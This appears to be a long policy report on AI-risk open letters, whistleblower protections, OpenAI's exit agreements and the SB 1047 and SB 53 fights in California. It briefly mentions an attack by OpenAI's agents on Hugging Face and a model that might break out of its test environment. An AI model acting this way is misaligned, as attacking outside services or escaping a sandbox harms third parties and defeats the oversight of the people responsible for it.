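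Employees of the leading labs signed too, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also on the list now. The three companies' chief executives have not signed, though all three signed the CAIS statement. Unlike that statement, an enforceable agreement could stop them from training or releasing a model. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did sign as organisations. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed as individuals.

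The call did not name any red lines, although many of its signatories had already signed the Beijing list. The organisers say that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. They offer examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that copy themselves without permission, but do not ask signatories to endorse them. Leaving the lines undefined made the call easier to sign for someone who cares about mass surveillance but doubts that AI will escape human control. It also postponed the hardest part of the negotiation and lets governments welcome red lines in general without giving anything up.

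The organisers cite treaties between Cold War rivals, and the inspectors who oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, as evidence that such agreements are possible. But they also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. An AI agreement would probably need inspections closer to those for chemical weapons. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could plausibly monitor the training of the biggest models, but a copied set of weights would be much harder to find.

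### American opposition and the deadline

Transformer predicted at the launch that the call was unlikely to change much, mainly because the US government opposed it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" or "have been influenced by Chinese companies". Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to counter "excessive foreign regulation". Two days after the launch, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Chinese signatures therefore give American opponents another reason to distrust the text, but an agreement without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

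The organisers' plan was also less ambitious than the call. They hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. By the end of the year they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing countries opening talks on a treaty. Even if all of this had happened, negotiations would only have been starting at the deadline, with enforcement still years away.

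The organisers report that by mid-2026 they had been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and had held six workshops. They report a workshop at the India summit but no endorsement by governments. Their claims of momentum need checking. They say that the same six kinds of risk, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up "independently" at every workshop, but they convened all the workshops themselves. They also list Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support since the launch, though he died five months before it.

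In early October 2026, less than three months before the deadline, no international agreement on AI red lines is in force, and there is no public sign of the resolution or treaty talks the organisers wanted. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but it did so before the call. In September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence, which gives them somewhere to discuss red lines but doesn't establish any.

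## What signing cost researchers, employees and organisers

In June 2024, four OpenAI employees signed a letter about AI risk only as "Anonymous" because they feared what their employer might do. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2025 call for red lines under their own names. Contracts or company statements document some of the consequences of speaking out, while others are reported only by the person affected. Some feared consequences never happened, though the fear may have kept people quiet.

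| Cost | Main example | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 | Dismissals documented, reason disputed |
| Money | Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity | Threat documented, but he kept the equity |
| Money | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested | Reported by him |
| Legal exposure | OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits in 2025 | Documented, motive disputed |
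| Professional reputation | Critics accused signatories of hype | Accusations documented, harm to careers mostly feared |
| Time | Hearings, reports and legal replies took people away from other work | New duties documented, hours unknown |
| Political attack | Officials and executives accused people of fear-mongering | Documented |

No case in the table shows an employer punishing someone simply for signing a letter.

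### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and they broke it even by admitting that it existed, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay, according to a passage Willison quotes from the same report. For many staff, this equity was worth millions of dollars.

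Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left that spring and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied to the Vox report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision an embarrassing mistake and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that days later Vox published leaked documents that he and other executives had signed. He may have signed without reading closely, but the documents gave the company wide power over its employees' main asset. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his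 stake. The company also promised to remove the ban from its standard paperwork.

Even if Altman's defence is entirely true, OpenAI's clause could still have worked, because a company that threatens to take back millions of dollars never has to do so if everyone keeps quiet. Some people who left Anthropic had also signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal the agreement.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

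On 4 June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They named risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, but their requests were about employees' freedom to speak. They argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers and weaknesses of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. In the signatories' view, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them properly, but confidentiality agreements prevent employees from doing so. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law is little help because it protects people who report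 illegal acts, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
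- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies because it lets an employee judge whether the other routes have failed. The employee can be wrong, and the confidential details could help a competitor or a criminal. To limit the danger, the signatories agreed to use an anonymous route first once an adequate one existed, but they wanted to remain free to go to the public until then. Without a right of this kind, a company could ignore a warning it received through its own hotline.

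Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which Kumar had already left. Of the five who still worked at one of the labs, only Nanda gave his name; the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Nanda was still at Google DeepMind when he gave his estimate of extinction risk in September 2026. The group is too small to reveal much about the two companies in general, but the employees' anonymity does show that some OpenAI staff took the risk of retaliation seriously in the month after the company had promised not to take away anyone's equity.

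Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google a year earlier so that he could speak freely. Their names helped because readers cannot check who an anonymous signatory is or what that person knows. But the three could not vouch for what was happening inside OpenAI, and they had no jobs there to lose.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, of which Altman was a member. The committee also included many of the company's existing directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. These arrangements fell well short of the independent body called for in the letter's second principle. OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle in May, before the letter, and Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage for that.

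### Dismissals with disputed reasons

In early October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The *Wall Street Journal* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had been outspoken. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Balesni posted on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. It also reports that Korbak wrote a day later that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

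Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and that the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

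OpenAI's account is plausible. Other employees had said equally alarming things that month, and any company has to control its confidential information. But OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot check its account. People who work with outside evaluators also have to decide every week what they may share, so it is easy to find fault with them. Whatever the true reason was, colleagues who cannot tell why the three lost their jobs have grounds to be more careful.

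The same difficulty had arisen in January of that year, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. It is just as hard for a company to disprove retaliation.

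Two of the pause letter's best-known critics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had lost their jobs at Google after co-writing "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about AI's present harms rather than extinction. Google's managers wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and the dispute ended with her departure in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later and accused her of moving confidential files. Both women probably suffered more for writing about AI's dangers than anyone did for signing the letters of 2023.

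### Whistleblower laws since 2024

California was the first state to pass a law protecting employees of frontier AI companies who report risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers reports of a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk that a model will help criminals empty a few thousand bank accounts would fall below that threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also narrowed which employees qualify and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

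Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. His office noted at the time that he had written to Altman the year before about OpenAI's restrictive agreements, so the bill's connection to those agreements is documented, while a connection to the "Right to Warn" letter is only plausible. The bill would close the gap that the letter's signatories complained of by letting employees report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security without having to show that anyone had broken a law. A company that retaliated could have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

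Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protection, use the Hugging Face attack to explain the difference between reporting a danger and reporting a crime. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether present law would have let OpenAI dismiss her, because she would have been reporting a danger. Government employees have had protection under the same wording as the proposed standard for decades, and courts have applied it without waiting for a catastrophe, though employers may worry that a vague standard would invite false alarms.

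The bill has not passed:

- **May 2025:** the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, as U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.
- **June 2026:** Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.
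- **July 2026:** a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46. The Democrats who blocked it objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending, not to anything about AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.
- **Late September 2026:** Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can stop. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

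Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November and seem eager to investigate AI companies, so someone will probably reintroduce the bill.

Even if the bill became law, it would do little for people who sign open letters, because it covers only warnings to Congress, federal authorities or the employee's own managers. The "Right to Warn" signatories also wanted freedom to warn the press and the public, but employees still depend on the companies' promises for that.

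### What academics describe

Professors with permanent posts are much safer, and there seems to be no documented case of one losing a post over an AI letter. They mostly describe fear and discomfort. David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians about fears for careers in the years before 2023, more than about any particular reprisal. Bengio found it emotionally difficult to question his own work.

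Time reported that some of the hostility towards signatories came from their own field. Critics published their accusations of distraction and hype, so these are easy to find, but scientists who make a public claim should expect public disagreement from colleagues. Disagreement becomes a professional cost when it affects grants, students or appointments, and there is hardly any evidence that it did.

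Bruce Schneier complained more specifically about the headlines that followed the CAIS statement. The researchers who signed a pause letter they partly disagreed with could easily have had the same experience, because signatories become associated with headlines they didn't write as well as the text they signed.

Researchers who explained why they declined to sign mostly objected to the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the pause letter asked for far too little, and Yann LeCun rejected its premise. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI that year, asked on his blog for a coherent reason to stop at that point and for six months. None of them mentioned being afraid, but researchers who stay silent out of fear are unlikely to say so publicly.

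Signing took nearly everyone a few minutes, but a few prominent signatories have lost research time to policy work. Bengio has chaired the international report on AI safety since the Bletchley summit, and he and Russell have both testified in the Senate.

### Subpoenas and political attacks on organisers

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that was campaigning for SB 53. That October he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted his private messages with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed FLI, which called the subpoena retaliation. NBC News counted at least seven subpoenaed non-profits in all, each of which had criticised OpenAI.

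Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. He said insurers then declined to cover the group. For an organisation with a handful of staff, being refused insurance could do more damage than the legal work.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained on X that the company wanted to know whether Elon Musk was funding or coordinating with groups that opposed its restructuring. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief that supported part of his case, and several other groups had begun to oppose the restructuring at about the same time. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk was neither funding them nor coordinating with them.

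Musk was suing OpenAI, so the company was entitled to ask who was helping him, and it was reasonable to ask FLI, which had taken money from him in 2015 and 2021. But Musk's possible role doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a California bill, or the names of journalists. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

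The subpoenas resemble the Senate's demand in 1960 for the names of Linus Pauling's helpers, although a company sent them in a civil case and nobody threatened Calvin with contempt. They could have a similar effect on third parties, because a former employee thinking of helping a non-profit draft a letter now has to consider that OpenAI's lawyers may ask for the emails.

Political attacks have mostly targeted companies and politicians. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain rules that would suit it. Leading the Future, a political fund set up that summer, had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Unlike professors who sign letters, Bores had chosen to enter politics.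 But organisers need politicians to act on what the signatories say, and the campaign against Bores may deter others from doing so.

### Attention, appointments and money

Some people have gained a good deal by speaking out. Britain appointed Bengio to chair the international report about five months after the CAIS statement came out. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including FLI and Jaan Tallinn. Given his reputation, he might well have had both the post and the money without signing anything. Still, readers of a future letter should know that FLI, one of the letters' organisers, now helps fund the work of their best-known signatory. Kokotajlo went from an unknown employee to one of the most quoted forecasters in the field, and his group's scenario *AI 2027* reached a large audience.

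Jacob Coxon gained and lost a great deal by resigning publicly. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had trained models at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

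He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months and that employees must stay six before any of their shares vest. He therefore forfeited his shares and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Two months later Anthropic went public and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.27 trillion, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). His loss may have been large, but no report gives a figure.

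However, he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Keeping the shares means he gave up less than the first headlines suggested, but it doesn't make his warning suspect, because the kind of slowdown he wants would probably lower their value.

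Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council that the companies were extremely reckless, as News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reported. AFP found in November that the attention had taken a toll, though he said he was more frightened about the state of the world than troubled in his own life.

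The press called Coxon a whistleblower, but Grassley's bill would probably not have protected him, because he was warning the public about what the race would push Anthropic to do later. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He could also have given his warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied while still employed there that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, many other lab employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026.

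### The people who did not sign

All these accounts come from people who spoke out. Suppose that 100 employees of a lab agree with a letter, and 60 of them believe they would lose their jobs if they signed. The other 40 sign, perhaps because they have savings or are too valuable to dismiss, and the company dismisses none of them. An outsider sees 40 signatures and no reprisals, and concludes that signing is safe. The 60 may have been right about the risk to themselves, but the outsider can't check because no list records who they are.

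A threat that silences everyone it targets leaves no victims on record, as with OpenAI's exit agreements before 2024. The public learned of the agreements because Kokotajlo and a few others refused the terms or talked to a reporter. Six people signed "Right to Warn" anonymously because they were worried about being named, and others were presumably too worried to sign at all.

We don't know how many others chose not to sign out of fear. Organisers would be wrong to attribute every missing name to fear, just as companies would be wrong to attribute it to contentment. Asking employees in confidence whether they had wanted to sign, and why they hadn't, would help to separate the reasons. It would be worth asking sceptics too, since a safety researcher whose grant comes from FLI's donors may have her own reasons not to sign a counter-statement.

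## Rival letters over California's SB 1047 in 2024

In 2024 scientists signed letters for and against a specific bill, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that propose a bill and campaign for it) were Encode Justice (later renamed Encode), Economic Security California Action and the political arm of CAIS. The bill's text is public, so anyone can check the scientists' claims against it.

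### What the bill required

The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but only lawmakers could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjusting them for inflation.

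The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Developers of covered models had to:

- protect the model from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, all before training began
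- test before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, a smaller version of what LAION had petitioned for.

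Wiener changed the bill considerably over the summer. In June it required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, set up a new regulatory division and had no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, as the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) shows. The final text required "reasonable care", dropped the division, enlarged the planned board from five members to nine, and set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models. According to a press release quoted in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, civil penalties replaced the criminal ones for perjury. Wiener also made a change that did not favour the companies, bringing the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

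### The letters in favour

On 7 August Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature, and gave the letter first to TIME. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that the bill did not require a licence or a regulator's permission, and that large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions voluntarily.

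They openly relied on their standing, writing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can reasonably object to paperwork and lawsuits over a danger it considers imaginary.

About 80 academics then signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. Nearly half were doctoral students, and others were lawyers or philosophers. They said they had "differing views about the bill" but all wanted Newsom to sign it, so, unlike some of the pause letter's signatories, they did not have to sign a text they only partly believed.

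About 120 current and former employees of AI companies endorsed the bill on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names and cited a report that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta). Some signatories stayed anonymous. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, although Sam Altman had told the Senate a year earlier that he supported licences, which are stricter than anything in SB 1047.

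### The opposition

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", published the most influential attack on SB 1047 in *Fortune* on 6 August. Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, "shackle" open-source development by requiring a kill switch, and be a "death knell" for academic AI. She wanted more public investment in research instead. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step".

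Researchers from seven University of California campuses, and postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement that week calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They worried that developers would release fewer open models and doubted that anyone could assess a model's dangerous capabilities scientifically, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, which also opposed the bill. In September *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* reached 228 signatures, headed by three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, and including Yann LeCun. Only about 20 of the names are listed with a university affiliation, and most of the rest were founders, investors and engineers. At least four people appear twice. Russell also teaches at Berkeley, so computer scientists there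 lobbied the governor on both sides.

The opposition in Congress came from Governor Newsom's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and he disputed several of her claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. They argued that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

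The open-source organisations Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group, were milder. They told Wiener that they supported his goals but thought the bill needed changes to avoid harming open-source developers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* cited the more than 1,200 people who had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness to support its view that open development is more secure. Those people had signed before SB 1047 existed, so they were not taking a position on the bill.

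### The claims checked against the text

| Claim | Made by | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A kill switch threatens programs that people have downloaded | Li | Wrong: developers must be able to shut down only the copies they control |
| Developers are liable when someone else misuses a model | Li | Partly right: only for critical harm, and only if they failed to take reasonable care |
| The threshold is computing power or a $100 million cost | Li | Wrong: a newly trained model must exceed both |
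| The bill does not address bias or deepfakes | Li | Right |
| Developers face criminal penalties | CalChamber | Right when published, but the August amendments removed them |
| Only models costing over $100 million are covered | Bengio and colleagues | Nearly right: some fine-tuned models costing over $10 million are too |
| Companies assess the risks themselves | Bengio and colleagues | Right, though auditors would check compliance |

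Li's error about the kill switch mattered most, because it was central to her argument about open source. The June version had defined a shutdown more loosely, which may have misled her. But seven weeks before her article, the Assembly committee had explained that developers needed to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction in *Dear Fei-Fei* and added that most of the requirements applied only to the largest models, which were far too expensive for a university to train.

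Li's argument about open-weight models was better than the one about the switch. Academics study these models, which companies like Meta have paid to train. A company that could be sued over altered copies of its model might stop publishing the weights, and universities would lose access even though the bill did not regulate them. Academics who supported the bill accepted that this could happen. They thought liability should discourage a release when the danger was "real and unreasonable", and that researchers in other fields also sometimes forgo work that is too dangerous. Both groups expected the bill to affect open models, but they disagreed about whether the models companies would withhold were likely to be dangerous.

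### Accusations about money

Opponents questioned the supporters' connections. Fortune (2024) noted that Dan Hendrycks of CAIS was advising Elon Musk's company xAI, and that CAIS's funder, Open Philanthropy, is closely tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed the supporters with "EA just doing EA things". One person who signed the veto letter claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, but he gave up his stake that summer after critics raised the conflict of interest. The bill would also have regulated xAI, and Musk called supporting it a "tough call".

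The journalist Garrison Lovely made the corresponding charge against Li in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. He writes that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which had organised the 2023 letter to President Biden and was fighting SB 1047. Neither her Fortune article nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this. The veto letter likewise lists LeCun only as a professor at New York University, although he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill.

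Readers should have known about these interests, but the interests do not show who was right. Li had also been urging Biden to invest in public AI research, so she had reasons unrelated to her investors to worry about universities. The 37 employees who contradicted their companies are harder to accuse of self-interest than anyone else in the dispute.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

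- **Size:** the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security".
- **Use:** it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model.
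- **Evidence:** it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's first reason was an objection to the threshold, which Li also disliked, but he complained that the bill left out smaller models, while she feared that it would reach universities and small firms. His second reason is close to the argument in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), in which trade groups and others complained that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse". His third resembles the argument in the congressional letter, and Lofgren, praising the veto, repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

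Newsom did not mention the kill switch, open source or harm to academic research, the main points of Li's article, and he rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He thought a California-only law might well be justified, whereas Lofgren wanted Washington to handle the issue. He therefore sounded more like Bengio and Hinton than like their critics on the dangers, but he did not name a scientist or cite a letter from either side.

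### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Senator Wiener's office says Newsom asked them for the kind of empirical analysis he had found missing from the bill.

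The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to verify developers' claims, and that companies report serious incidents. It also argued that policymakers should consider evidence from modelling and tests as well as from harms that have already happened. The group thus partly agreed with Bengio and his co-signatories, who had wanted lawmakers to act before a catastrophe.

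Wiener used the report to strengthen SB 53, a narrower bill that turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects some whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require annual independent audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size.

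SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on the biggest companies. Newsom had objected to regulating only the largest models, yet he signed a law that does so. That objection therefore probably mattered less than the duties SB 53 left out, which were also the ones companies disliked most.

### What the letters changed

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, before any of these letters appeared, so the supporters' letters did not create its majority. The Assembly committee did draw on one earlier letter, "Right to Warn". It opened its June analysis by quoting three paragraphs of the letter and used the employees' warning about extinction to argue for the bill, though it may well have backed the bill anyway.

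Opponents can point to more signs of influence. By August the number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the $10 million minimum and the limit to models "controlled by the developer" reflected concerns from the open-source community. Anthropic also won changes to the companies' legal duties, according to Fortune (2024), and then declined to support or oppose the final bill outright. But these concessions came from months of negotiation as well as letters, and they did not satisfy the main critics. On 19 August Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still found "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

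Li's influence is the easiest to trace. The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited her article, and Pelosi called her California's top AI academic, according to Lovely. Citing Li thus helped senior Democrats oppose a bill from their own party, and Newsom then asked her to help design what came next. Neither Newsom nor his staff has said that her article decided the veto, and he was also hearing from Google, OpenAI, investors and Pelosi.

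While the bill was pending, Wiener admitted that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is", as quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. After the veto, Nathan Calvin, then at CAIS's political arm, said in a statement released by Wiener's office that the bill had "inspired a national movement". The four professors later signed an open letter by Hinton, Bengio and colleagues that backed another California bill, SB 813, and praised it for preserving innovation.

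## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

SB 53 requires frontier model developers to publish their safety plans, but it does not limit what they may build. On 22 October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed the law, FLI launched a statement calling for such a limit.

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is:

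- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The rest of the statement is a short preamble listing fears that range from economic obsolescence to extinction. It includes nothing about who should impose the prohibition or how to enforce it. FLI wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, much as CAIS had wanted to do for concern about extinction.

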